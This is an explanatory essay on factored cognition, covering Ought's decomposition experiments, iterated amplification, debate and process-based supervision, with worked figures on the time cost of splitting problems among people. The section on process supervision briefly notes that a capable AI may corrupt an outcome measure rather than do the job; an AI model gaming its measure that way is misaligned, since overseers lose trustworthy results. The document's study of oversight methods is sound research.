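# Human decomposition as the bottleneck in factored cognition experiments

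## What factored cognition is and where the splitting happens

Factored cognition is a way of solving a hard cognitive task by splitting it into many small, mostly independent subtasks, each done by a person or AI model that knows little about the whole. Ought, a nonprofit research group, made the idea its main project in 2018 and spent about two years testing it with human participants, because language models could not yet do open-ended reasoning. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who had worked at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded the group to apply machine learning to human deliberation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave it $525,000 in early support. The group has since wound down. Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off a company, Elicit, that most of its staff had moved there, and that it expected to do very little itself for some years.

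Ought's *Factored Cognition* web page introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and fifteen minutes can answer many questions, but not a question about a branch of physics she has never heard of. Suppose she can delegate to 100 assistants, each a copy of herself with fifteen minutes to work, who are so fast that she gets their answers immediately, and that each assistant can delegate to 100 more. With these two levels of assistants, there are 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workers, who together do about 2,525 hours of thinking, although none of them thinks for longer than fifteen minutes. The question is whether their combined work can match that of one person who spends 2,525 hours on the problem.

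### One question worked by hand

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the root question "What is 351 × 5019?" as an example. The worker who receives it writes two subquestions, "What is 300 × 5019?" and "What is 50 × 5019?", and each goes to a different worker, who sees only that subquestion. They answer 1,505,700 and 250,950. The original worker then asks another worker for 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019, gets 1,761,669, and returns that as the answer to the root question.

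The three subquestions are a decomposition of the root question. All three are leaves, meaning questions that a worker answers directly. The tree is the whole branching record, and every question or judgment in it is a step. If the worker who received 300 × 5019 had found it too hard, she could have asked someone else for 3 × 5019 and appended two zeros, which would have added a level to the tree. Recombination is turning the subanswers into an answer to the root. Here the root worker also delegated part of the recombination, because the final addition was one of the leaves.

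She chose those three sums herself. If she had written 30 instead of 300, the leaf workers would have correctly returned 150,570 and 250,950, but adding these to 5,019 would have given 406,539, which is too low by 1,355,130. Ought points to this weakness in any recursive scheme, where a mistake at the top ruins the result and a mistake lower down carries into the answers above it unless whoever uses the subanswer is careful.

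A subtask is self-contained if a worker can solve it without knowing the larger question it serves, as with "What is 50 × 5019?" but not "What is the second product?" In Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), the transcript of a talk, Stuhlmüller describes how the group meant to keep subtasks self-contained. Each question gets its own workspace, where a user can take notes, ask subquestions or reply. Information enters a workspace only through its question and the answers to its subquestions. If every workspace goes to a different user for a short time, nobody can build up an unwritten understanding of the problem and carry it from one part to the next. Whoever writes a subquestion therefore has to foresee what the next worker will need.

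Some material is too long to fit inside a question, so Ought added pointers, which are references that a worker can open or pass along unopened. A question about why a character crashed a car can then include a pointer to the whole novel. Pointers make the scheme computationally universal, meaning that it can run any algorithm given enough steps. Stuhlmüller concluded that if factored cognition fails on some problem, it must be because people working in short, isolated steps did not come up with the right procedure, since the framework could have run it. His example of a hard case was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader draws on concepts built up over many earlier exercises, while a chain of strangers working for fifteen minutes each has to write all of those concepts down.

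### Splitting, solving, and combining or checking

Any system of this kind has to split the question, solve the leaves, and combine or check the answers. These three jobs are hard to tell apart in the multiplication example, because anyone who can do one can do the others. They are easier to distinguish in an estimation question from Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), which asks how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a very small frog. The breakdown is to find the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, then divide the first by the second. Whoever splits the question has to see that cells fill the body, so that a ratio of volumes gives a count, but doesn't need to know either volume. The solver has to find the two volumes but doesn't need to know what they are for, and a pocket calculator can do the combining.

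So different parties can do the three jobs. In Ought's experiments, people did all three. Some of the solvers were what Ought (2018) calls oracles, participants with full background information and no time limit who directly answered the subquestions that would have revealed least about whether decomposition works. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) instead uses a language model for all three. The model lists subquestions, answers each one in a separate prompt with an isolated context, and then answers the original question in a last prompt that contains the collected subquestions and answers. In *Composition-Grounded Data Synthesis for Visual Reasoning* (2025), a model that handles both images and text splits questions about charts. Given a question that compares growth in energy with growth in public services, it lists three steps: read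 off one percentage, read off the other, and compute the difference.

The method does not require a person to do the splitting. When a problem has a known structure, even a short fixed program can split it. The first training experiment on iterated amplification, discussed below, used such a program instead of a person.

Checking means accepting or rejecting an existing answer, whereas combining means building an answer from subanswers. The difficulty of checking varies enormously. A program can verify a formal proof line by line, but nobody can verify in an afternoon that a city chose the right transit system.

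### Using a breakdown to answer and using it to judge

In factored generation, people use a breakdown to produce an answer, as in the multiplication, while in factored evaluation they use it to judge an answer that someone else has produced. In Ought's example, the generation task is to list all the nouns in a sentence, and the evaluation task is to choose whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to that request. Ought began with generation and at first called it simply factored cognition. By late 2019, according to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, the group was using "factored cognition" as the umbrella term for both.

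Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives a fuller example. Someone wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another says yes, because the operation pays for itself over ten years. The person asking cannot tell which is right, but she can ask which factors matter, how the two options compare on them, and what decision follows. If she cannot judge the answers to the first question either, she can split it again by asking which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts. If one expert replies "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and another "fraud, cancer risk", she can read the posts and see who reported them correctly. That judgment helps her judge the answers to the question above it, and so on up to the original question about surgery.

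Ought preferred evaluation partly because checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku, and partly because rebuilding answers from small pieces is wasteful where experts already give good ones. The experts now do the solving, but the judge still has to find subquestions that reduce an unfamiliar dispute to something she can judge for herself. Humans therefore do the splitting in both forms, unless someone gives that job to a machine.

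### Why AI safety researchers cared

Interest in factored cognition came from the problem that training a model on a task requires a measure of how well it is doing, and for many important tasks no person can supply one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where each real outcome takes about ten years to observe. The paper proposes iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who is helped by copies of that model, then repeats the process. Call the person H, the model X and the question Q. H writes a subquestion Q₁, the model returns A₁ = X(Q₁), H writes another, and after k rounds H gives a final answer A. X is then trained to produce A from Q in a single step. The improved X becomes the assistant in the next round, so H can start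 from better subanswers and reach a better A. At the beginning X answers at random and H effectively works alone. Later H mostly coordinates, and the paper allows that a sophisticated X might even take over choosing the subquestions.

All of this depends on the assumption, stated by Christiano and colleagues, that a person can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy. The coordination can be inefficient, since X still has something to learn even if ten copies do only 10 per cent better than one. The trained model also does not have to follow the decomposition that produced its training answers.

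If training were perfect and never stopped, it would produce what Paul Christiano named HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a person who answers a question with help from copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on. Hubinger (2020) argues in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that such a tree of people could match other advanced AI as long as a person can always break a task that is too hard for him into easier ones. It would fall short if hard problems need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. The condition only has to hold for the people who would supply the training data, who may have had long practice. Ought tried to test this condition in experiments with real people before the models existed. Stuhlmüller later added to his talk that factored cognition is a research question about whether complex tasks can be broken into small, meaningful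 pieces. Even if they can, someone would still have to show how to train a safe system with the pieces, so the experiments could not have validated the whole program.

### A human splitter and an AI solver

AI models can now do much of the solving, so a person and an AI can divide the work. The person reads the problem and chooses the subtasks. The AI solves each one and returns an answer with something that a person or a program can check and then accept or reject. The person then combines the accepted answers, or changes the breakdown and tries again. A subtask whose answer comes with such a check is a certified subtask. The clearest example is in mathematics, where a mathematician states the intermediate claims, the AI proves them formally, and a proof checker verifies the proofs.

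A certificate covers only its own leaf and doesn't establish whether that leaf was the right one, as the slip from 300 to 30 shows. In mathematics, the checker can also verify that the intermediate claims together imply the theorem, so a bad breakdown at least fails visibly, but nobody has such a check for the eye surgery example.

The price of this arrangement is whatever it gives up against one in which the same AI also chooses the breakdown, or leaves the problem whole if that works better, with the solver and the checker unchanged. There are two things to lose. Throughput is the amount of finished and accepted work per hour of human time, or per hour of clock time where the text says so. Write T for throughput and S for the share of problems solved. Then:

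- throughput loss = 1 − T(person splits) / T(AI splits)
- capability loss = S(AI splits) − S(person splits)

Overhead is the working time that a split task needs divided by the time one person needs for the whole task, so it compares splitting with not splitting. Throughput loss instead compares two splitters.

Either loss can occur without the other. In an invented example, an AI splits ten problems and all ten get solved. A person spends a quarter of an hour on each, posing the problem and reading the result, which gives 10 / 2.5 = 4 solved problems per human hour. If Ann does the splitting instead, she finds a good breakdown every time but needs two hours per problem, so her throughput is 10 / 20 = 0.5. The throughput loss is 1 − 0.5/4 = 87.5 per cent, and the capability loss is zero. Ben spends a quarter of an hour on each of seven problems, which all get solved, and sees immediately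 that he doesn't know how to divide the other three. His throughput is 7 / 1.75 = 4, so there is no throughput loss, but the share solved falls from 100 to 70 per cent, a capability loss of 30 percentage points. Hiring more people like Ann would make up for her slowness, but the three problems Ben can't divide would remain unsolved however many people like him were hired.

The size of Ann's loss depends on how time is measured. If the AI needs ten hours to solve the leaves of each problem, and the problems are done one at a time, a problem takes 10.25 hours when the AI splits it and 12 hours when Ann does. Per hour of total time, the loss is then 1 − 10.25/12, or about 15 per cent. A time limit has an even larger effect. With a limit of one hour of human time per problem, Ann would finish none of the ten, and her capability loss would rise from zero to 100 points although she is no worse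 at splitting than before. A capability loss figure therefore means little without the time limit used.

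## The main views on what people can split and who should do it

Researchers disagree about whether real people are more like Ann in the invented example, who is slow but always finds a breakdown, or Ben, who is quick but has no idea how to divide three problems out of ten. They also disagree about whether a person should do the splitting at all. These disagreements have produced four positions, with some overlap in who has supported them. Paul Christiano helped write both the proposal in which a person splits the question and the one in which AI debaters do most of the splitting, and Ought argued for three of the four positions at one time or another.

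### People split cognitive problems badly

Sceptics point out that skilled people have divided cognitive work among themselves for centuries, often with a lot of money at stake, and think they are still bad at it. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows what the deal is supposed to achieve but not the law, while her lawyer knows the law but has only her description of the deal. Someone with both kinds of knowledge would usually write a better contract, because he would notice when a legal detail affected something the owner cares about but never thought to mention. A product designer has the same trouble with the engineer who writes the code, and a house buyer with an honest mortgage adviser. Nobody has found a general solution, even though one would be worth a fortune.

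Part of the explanation is that the pieces of a real problem depend on each other in ways that nobody foresees. Suppose ten engineers are designing an instrument with a laser, a programmable chip and some signal-processing software. The best fix for a fault in the laser may be a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip that is too small may be to remove a feature that users never needed. An engineer only sees such a fix if she understands several parts at once, which is why the members of a good team spend so much time explaining things to each other. Ten people can manage this, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would use up all their time explaining. Factored cognition divides the work among far more people and gives each of them far less time.

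None of this denies that large groups achieve more than individuals. A hundred people have a hundred times as many hours, and if all else fails one of them can do the whole job alone. The sceptics' claim is about groups in which nobody does a large part of the work, since those are the groups that factored cognition needs. They also allow exceptions. A production line is a good breakdown of a manufacturing problem, and so is a competitive market in interchangeable goods. They are more hopeful about mathematics, too, than about anything that touches the real world. But a general method for making AI safe would have to work on every subproblem that comes up, and then on the subproblems of those, and a single one that people cannot divide without missing something crucial would be enough to defeat it. (People who put the case this bluntly concede that they are overstating it.)

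If the sceptics are right about this, even a high success rate does not help much. If people can divide 99 per cent of subproblems, and a project has 200 that must all be divided, the chance of dividing all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, assuming failures are independent.

The calculation assumes that a subproblem nobody can divide is also one that nobody can solve. That was nearly true when the workers at the leaves had fifteen minutes each. But if the solver is an AI that can handle large problems, the person can give it the indivisible subproblems whole, and only those that are also too hard for the AI remain unsolved. If the AI fails on one in ten of these, the failure rate per subproblem falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the chance of finishing the project rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the "one bad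 subproblem" argument depends on the solvers being weak.

Another reply from defenders of factored cognition is that companies are a poor guide. Economists who explain why firms and markets are inefficient nearly always assume that the people in them want different things, as when an employee exaggerates her share of the credit or a seller hides a defect. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in their models disappears. Copies of one person, or of one AI model, would have no rival departments and no careers to protect, and there could be so many of them that even very laborious coordination would be practical.

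Sceptics answer that the difficulty has more to do with information than with politics. Colleagues who want the same thing still find it useful to put a price on each other's time, because neither knows how valuable the other's time is. Start-ups of about twenty people who trust each other have plenty of coordination problems. And a copy who understands a problem still has to explain it to a copy who doesn't. They add that in a large tree somebody decides at every step which answers to pass up, so a persuasive wrong answer may get further than a dull correct one even if everybody is honest.

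The sceptics seem to be right on this point. Ought's early participants were volunteers who, according to Stuhlmüller, knew the research background and the problem it was meant to solve, so conflicting interests can hardly explain much of their trouble with splitting questions. Someone who splits problems for an AI doesn't face office politics either. Their difficulty, like the business owner's, is putting what they know into a question for a solver that doesn't know it.

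### The trees were too small and the participants unpractised

Christiano and colleagues also compare factored cognition with human organisations, but they reach the opposite conclusion because they require much less from a decomposition. They point out that organisations often do far better than individuals despite their problems, and that copies of a model X are easier to coordinate than a staff. The copies have no conflicting preferences, and they can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel. Most importantly, the collaboration can be inefficient as long as it helps at all.

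In their transit example, the person asks which of the two designs is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The person then splits usefulness into the groups of passengers each design serves well or badly, the likely demand, and the usual delays, and splits cost into construction, maintenance, and disruption to the city. Writing such a list takes no special skill. A last copy of X reads the subanswers and answers the original question. If its answer is even slightly better than that of a copy that hasn't read them, it is worth training on. If every round added 10 per cent on some measure of quality, and training lost none of it, quality would more than double in eight rounds, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.14.

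The argument still needs a gain in every round. Let p be how well X performs alone, and let g(p) be what the person's breakdown adds. Training makes progress while g(p) is above zero and stops at the first level where it reaches zero. Gains are easy at the start, because X knows little and almost any help is useful. Later, the person has to find subquestions that improve X's answers even though X may already be better than she is at the whole task. Human experiments measure g(p) only where the solvers are people. Christiano and colleagues offer reasons to expect gains beyond that, but no evidence. They state that their own experiments, in which a fixed program did the splitting, do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

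The argument also depends on the size of the trees. If each question leads to two subquestions, and training runs for 99 rounds without loss, the resulting model approximates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 people, or roughly 10³⁰. Defenders of the idea doubt that a few dozen volunteers can reveal much about a tree that large, in which people could try thousands of bad breakdowns to find a good one. They never expected small groups to solve hard textbook exercises. Sceptics reply that bureaucracies do not usually get better as they grow. Also, if only trees of that size count, no experiment with people could ever show the defenders' view to be wrong.

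In a July progress update, Ought (2018) reported only informal tests with single users. It planned more extensive experiments but intended to put them off until its software supported automation by caching, which means storing what a person did with a question and reusing it when the question comes up again. In the meantime, it wanted to run a cheap trial with about five participants to find out how much harder it is to split questions when the workers are isolated and no single person writes the whole tree.

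Stuhlmüller later explained that the experiments had stayed small because they had so far been meant to get good feedback on the set-up, which had been changing a lot from week to week. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop at any point and scale up. Longer experiments with paid contractors were to come next. If his explanation is right, the early results are better evidence about unfinished experimental designs than about how well people can split problems.

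Ought had hoped that participants who played its evaluation experiments as a game, with rules and feedback, would discover good strategies for asking subquestions. By late 2019 it had concluded that this approach was not effective. Many of the strategies suited only the particular rules and texts, and Ought decided that a few people would have to focus on the problem, preferably people with some background in probability and logic. Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, took the difficulty as a sign that training human overseers is especially important. Someone sceptical that training would help could cite the same difficulty, since Ought's own employees, who had thought about the problem as long as anyone, also had trouble coming up with good strategies.

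Stuhlmüller gave a reason to be cautious about all the usual examples in notes on what he would change in his 2018 talk. He had shown people breaking down concrete questions, such as numerical estimates, and he called this "a bit of a sleight of hand". He thought people splitting problems far beyond their own abilities would in effect have to specify general methods for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which seemed harder to get right.

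The "helps at all" standard, whatever its merits in training, is much too low for a person who splits live problems for an AI, because nobody trains on her breakdown afterwards and builds on the gain. If she spends two hours raising the chance of a solution by one percentage point, and the AI could have found an equally good breakdown in a minute, she has wasted almost all of that time.

### AI should propose the breakdown and people should judge it

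If finding good subquestions is the hard part, one remedy is to stop asking people to write them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. They arrived at the idea while trying to understand iterated amplification better, and they compare the two methods by dividing amplification into three jobs. An Answerer answers questions, a Questioner turns a question into subquestions, and a Checker uses the subquestions and their answers to settle on a final answer. In the basic version of amplification, the Questioner learns by imitating subquestions that people wrote. In debate, the opposing debater takes the Questioner's job and learns it by trying to win.

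Amplification therefore works if lying is harder than questioning a lie, when both the questioner and the judge are human. Debate works if lying is harder than arguing against a lie before a human judge. As Irving and colleagues point out, this means debate can succeed even if it is superhumanly difficult to find subquestions that would expose a false answer.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Suppose there are 1,024 possible places and a person can compare two at a time. A tree of such comparisons needs ten levels, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In a debate, Alice names a place, Bob searches for a better one and names it if there is one, and the judge compares only those two. Irving and colleagues add that amplification would gain the same advantage if its Questioner learned by trying to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies, but that would also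 mean giving the splitting to an AI.

Ought moved some way towards this position in March 2019, when it switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. It cited the ease of checking and the waste of rebuilding answers that experts already have, and gave two further reasons. First, any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree. Ought could keep the tree manageable by letting experts answer whole branches directly, so that participants worked only on the hardest ones. If an adversary then chose which branch to open, and won by finding one where the splitting failed, the setup would already be close to factored evaluation. Second, a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs information about which of its imperfect attempts is better. A judge who compares two answers provides this information, which a demonstrated breakdown doesn't contain.

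In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was honest about a music review. She could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions. Several strategies that came out of the experiments had the experts work out how she should proceed. Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask the experts which procedure to use to decide between the answers, and then follow it. In another, the experts began by setting out a complete argument for each answer in a standard hierarchical form, and the judge only had to check the two arguments. Ought thought that none of the strategies was sufficient alone.

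Large trees also remained a problem. One ran for more than two months and 42 subquestions without reaching an answer. Ought then introduced a rule under which the two experts agreed on one branch to explore and conceded the rest, which took another choice away from the judge. Ought expected machine learning to eventually produce the breakdowns, answers and judgments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have since worked out how little a judge would have to read. For example, Alice might claim that a long calculation comes out as 0 and write down the result of every elementary step. Bob disputes this by pointing to one step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, looks up Alice's values for the step's result and its two inputs, and redoes the step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps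 must be wrong, so an honest Bob can always find it. A dishonest Bob cannot find a wrong step if every step is right.

For a calculation of s steps, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no symbol. With 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the same method works for every problem that a debate of practical length can settle. The debaters can apply it to the judge's own reasoning, with Alice writing out each step and Bob pointing to a mistake. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. When the answer depends on the whole input, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

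This is a strong result in favour of leaving the breakdown to AI, but it measures the judge's work in bits rather than time. The theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that each step is a logical operation anyone could check in a second. In the dispute about eye surgery, Bob might point to the sentence "this complication is rare at her age", which could take the judge a week to check. The human time that debate saves therefore depends on how small and clear the debaters make the steps.

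Advocates of debate accept that an AI may find the reasoning behind an answer, but they want people to be able to follow each step. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, alignment researcher Sam Bowman says the goal of human-moderated debate between AI systems is that, whenever people rely on an answer, a human has fully understood why it is correct by the end of the process.

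### People should write the breakdown, or at least understand it

That requirement is central to *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), in which Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explain why Ought continued with decomposition once language models could do the work. They distinguish outcome-based AI systems, which learn whatever makes their final results score well, from process-based systems, which follow a breakdown that people can understand and supervise step by step. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many such telescopes unfold.

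Ought gives the example of someone wondering whether to take iron supplements. She clarifies what benefit she hopes for, searches for studies, and checks whether each one addresses her question, was a randomised trial, and has an acceptable risk of bias. She discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, she relaxes the question and searches again. An AI can do each step and a person can check it, although nobody will find out what would have happened to her without the supplements.

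Stuhlmüller and Byun expect two benefits. One is that AI becomes useful where results come too late or never, as in forecasts over decades or policy decisions. The other is safety. Any measure of results is only a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the job. People may be able to avoid that if they understand what every component does and why it does it well. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction", though they claim only that it reduces the danger. Stuhlmüller also prefers steps that don't share the larger context, because the written reasoning must then be complete and must actually produce the conclusion.

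That is an argument for breakdowns that people can understand, whereas Christiano and colleagues give a reason for people to write them. Nobody has an independent measure of how good a transit system is, so a person's values enter through the questions she asks and how she weighs the answers. If such a measure existed, they note, an AI could search for whatever worked best, and nobody would need a human breakdown. The reason is therefore much weaker when a checker can settle whether an answer is right. For a formal proof, a person's values affect which theorem is worth proving but hardly affect which intermediate claims should lead to it.

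Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. They also recall that research on vision and language began with structured systems, which were replaced by end-to-end systems that performed much better. They suggest that a component of a process-based system might protect it by rejecting any change that left another component without an understandable role. A commenter on Ought's essay doubted that the people running such a system would ever add such a rule, given the pressure on them to improve results. He thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost, since a developer can reuse one general vision network in many robots. Another comment on the essay raised the possibility that limited human supervision would do more good if people used it to specify the desired outcome better.

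Even so, Ought's essay allows either the designer or the system itself to split a task, because splitting "is another subtask, after all". Speaking about Elicit, Ought's research assistant, Stuhlmüller said that AI assistants would do more and more of the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for this change. None of them, then, goes as far as a strict rule that only people may split tasks.

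If a person has to write the breakdown, the system is limited to what she can think of, and she has to spend time thinking of it. If she only has to approve a breakdown that an AI wrote, the system is limited to what she can follow, which is presumably a good deal more, and she spends her time reading instead. Both rules exclude breakdowns that work but that nobody understands.

### Where the views part on the facts

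Much of this dispute is about values and about future systems, but six of the disagreements concern matters that people can measure.

1. How much longer does a problem take when people split it? Sceptics expect the explaining to multiply the working time. Christiano and colleagues could live with a large multiple in training, but a person with a queue of live problems could not.

2. Do errors pile up or cancel out? A large tree depends on many judgments by people who cannot see the whole, so it needs other steps to catch their mistakes. A debate may depend on a single judgment, and then the judge has to get that one right.

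3. Does practice help? If people with months of training split no better than newcomers, the excuse that Ought's participants were unpractised fails. A large improvement would undercut the sceptics' appeal to how badly ordinary offices work.

4. Do AI systems find better breakdowns than people, with the same solver and the same checker? The argument for debate implies that they should, particularly where there are many possible subquestions. A sceptic might expect little difference, on the grounds that a model which learned from human writing may have learned to split problems as badly as its authors did.

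5. Can one breakdown serve for many problems? Two hours of Ann's time are expensive for a single theorem and cheap for a method that an AI can apply to a thousand. The answer also determines how many examples an AI would need in order to take over the splitting from her.

6. What does a human breakdown protect against? It would have to prevent some harm that people would miss if they only read and approved a breakdown written by an AI. Otherwise the strict rule costs time and solved problems and buys nothing in return.

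## How much extra time it takes to split a problem among people

In the second half of 2018, Ought ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments, half with a web app called Mosaic and half with a simpler one called Relay. Mosaic participants split a question into a tree and worked on isolated pieces of it, while Relay participants took turns on one shared document. These experiments are the most direct evidence there is on overhead, the ratio of split to solo working time, but they are not very good evidence because Ought was mainly trying to learn how to run such experiments, and neither set had a second group solve the same problems alone for comparison.

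### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

Ought ran seven hour-long Mosaic sessions online over two months, roughly once a week. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. All but one session used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Participants saw one workspace at a time and usually had 90 seconds for it. They had to give part of their time budget to any subquestion they wrote.

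Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours when split among participants, who finished only a few of the questions they attempted. On these figures, the overhead could be anywhere from 60/10 = 6 to 120/5 = 24 times. If the shorter questions took one hour and the longer ones two, it was 12 times in both cases. At that overhead, a 90-second turn makes as much progress as 90/12 = 7.5 seconds of one person's uninterrupted work.

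Ought does not specify whether the 1 to 2 hours are clock time or the combined working time of all participants. It attributes the unfinished questions to the one-hour length of the sessions, which suggests clock time. But it also thinks participants could have solved many or all of them with more "total time", which suggests combined time. If the hours are clock time, the overhead has to be multiplied by the number of people working on each question. In the second session, for instance, participants worked on five questions, so seven to ten people spread evenly would come to 1.4 to 2 people per question.

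| What the 1 to 2 hours mean | Calculation | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Working time, summed | 60/10 to 120/5 | 6 to 24 |
| Clock time, people spread over five questions | 1.4 × 6 to 2 × 24 | 8.4 to 48 |
| Clock time, everybody on one question | 7 × 6 to 10 × 24 | 42 to 240 |

The last row is unlikely to describe a normal session, since Mosaic's software was designed to spread the work over all the questions. The number of unfinished questions doesn't help to choose between the other two rows, because participants would have run out of time on some questions even on the more favourable reading. Five questions at 1 to 2 working hours each would need 5 to 10 hours, and a session supplied 7 to 10 hours at most, some of which went on discussing strategy. These sessions can't narrow the overhead much further than somewhere between 6 and 48.

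Participants may have been able to split the questions even though the overhead was large. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with a bit more practice and more time per question, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". But Ought also thought these questions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem, which seems right, since a teenager can answer them in ten minutes.

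Some of the overhead came from the set-up. The 90-second limit forced people to split questions, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the task unnecessarily hard. Ought became more optimistic about limiting bandwidth, for example by letting each workspace take in and send out at most 400 characters. This still prevents anyone from absorbing the whole passage, but leaves time to think of a good subquestion. It may not reduce the total working time, because people will probably think for longer if they can.

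The extra time was also why Ought introduced its fully informed oracles. They suited Ought's purposes, but sessions with oracles can't be used to measure the overhead, because the oracles answer whole branches directly, which leaves out much of the work that a tree without them would need.

Ought had also expected that a human manager could hand out the work. That meant keeping two people from working in the same workspace, dividing effort evenly among the root questions, and making sure subquestions were resolved before the questions they served. This was harder than expected, and sessions with many users became practical only after software took over the job. Other coordination problems remained. For example, participants never settled whether someone who couldn't use her time budget well should use it up anyway or give it back.

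### Ten-minute turns on programming puzzles

Relay imposed much less structure. Ben Goldhaber, who built the app and ran the games for Ought, used puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a Google document and write code in an online editor. Then the next player took over the notes and code. The game ended when somebody computed the correct answer, which the website checks automatically.

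Players in Relay didn't have to write self-contained subtasks, and each could read the whole problem and everything earlier players had left. Relay therefore tests how well people hand over work more than how well they split it. Time is easier to measure in Relay than in Mosaic because only one person works at a time, so an hour of work always means one person working for an hour.

By December 2018, 98 people had signed up and spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts at 40 problems, four of which they solved. (A later count was 103 programmers and 48 hours.) The organisers estimated that one of their players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

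Dividing 48 hours by four solved problems gives 12 hours for each, which is 12/1.5 = 8 times the slowest solo estimate and 12/(1/3) = 36 times the fastest. These ratios are similar to Mosaic's, but they include the time spent on the other 36 problems, most of which never had much chance of being solved. With 281 attempts at 40 problems, the average problem got about seven turns, or 70 minutes. A player working alone on one of the harder puzzles would not have finished in that time either. Fifteen of the problems got at most four turns, or 40 minutes.

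The estimate is much lower if we count only the solved problems. Players solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three turns, each building quickly on the work already there. This took at most 30 minutes, or 1.5 times the fastest solo estimate. But the problems a relay solves are likely to be the ones that suit it, so this figure is probably too low by about as much as the other is too high.

The longest chain offers a better test because its players had plenty of time. Forty-one people worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, a puzzle about counting the numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. At 10 minutes each, their turns add up to 410 minutes, about 4.6 times the longest solo estimate of 90 minutes, and they still didn't have the answer. If that estimate holds for this puzzle, the overhead was greater than 4.6 by an unknown amount.

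One faulty line of code probably contributed to the failure. The program recorded which digits had already appeared in a number, but this line marked the first digit as absent. It would have missed 9876543210, for example, because the 9 appears only at the beginning. The bug survived to the last player in the chain because the program had become long and complicated, and ten minutes was too short to both understand the code and find the bug. Someone working alone could easily have written the same line, but would already have known the rest of the program when looking for the mistake.

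Goldhaber's players also came close on other problems. Seven people made significant progress on the puzzle Empty Chairs, and thirteen attempts at another, A Scoop of Blancmange, produced an answer that was off by only a hundred-millionth. Both count as failures in the total of four out of 40.

The organisers cautioned against reading much into the comparison with solo work, and not only because players were spread thinly over the problems. They had no control group. Skill at Project Euler varied widely, and Ought thought that some players could not have solved these problems even without the relay, so it is hard to tell which failures the handovers caused. Players also needed several attempts to get a feel for the game, but most took part in only a few problems. Newcomers tend to get as far as they can in their ten minutes, when setting up the next player would often help more. The organisers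 concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than one person.

That conclusion is fair but modest. The missing control group is the most serious of these problems, and it would have been easy to fix. Having a few dozen players work alone on the same puzzles, under the same rules about tools, would have shown how long the puzzles take and how many players can solve them at all.

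### What the players remembered

One player recalled that some problems were easy to continue, while others came with a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took his whole ten minutes. He made the most progress when the notes contained exact instructions. On a problem about prime numbers, for instance, he had to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which he could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. The rules did not require players to write self-contained subtasks like this one. It was not always possible to do so, because finding a bug usually requires understanding both the problem and the code.

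Most of the strategies that seemed to help Ought's players were ways to make that kind of turn more common. Players spent part of their time restating the problem in simpler terms and organising the notes for whoever came next. They wrote tests for parts of the program and kept a list of tasks, marking which were ready to do and which had to be made more concrete first. Some labelled their notes with square brackets or struck out text to show later players what to ignore. Ought considered these ideas reasonable but did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies are best.

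A sceptic of factored cognition has relayed a much harsher account from a participant, in which the shared document was mostly useless. Players reportedly spent their turns trying to catch up, constantly repeated each other's work, and made little progress that anyone could build on. Eventually one person, supposedly usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the entire problem in a single turn.

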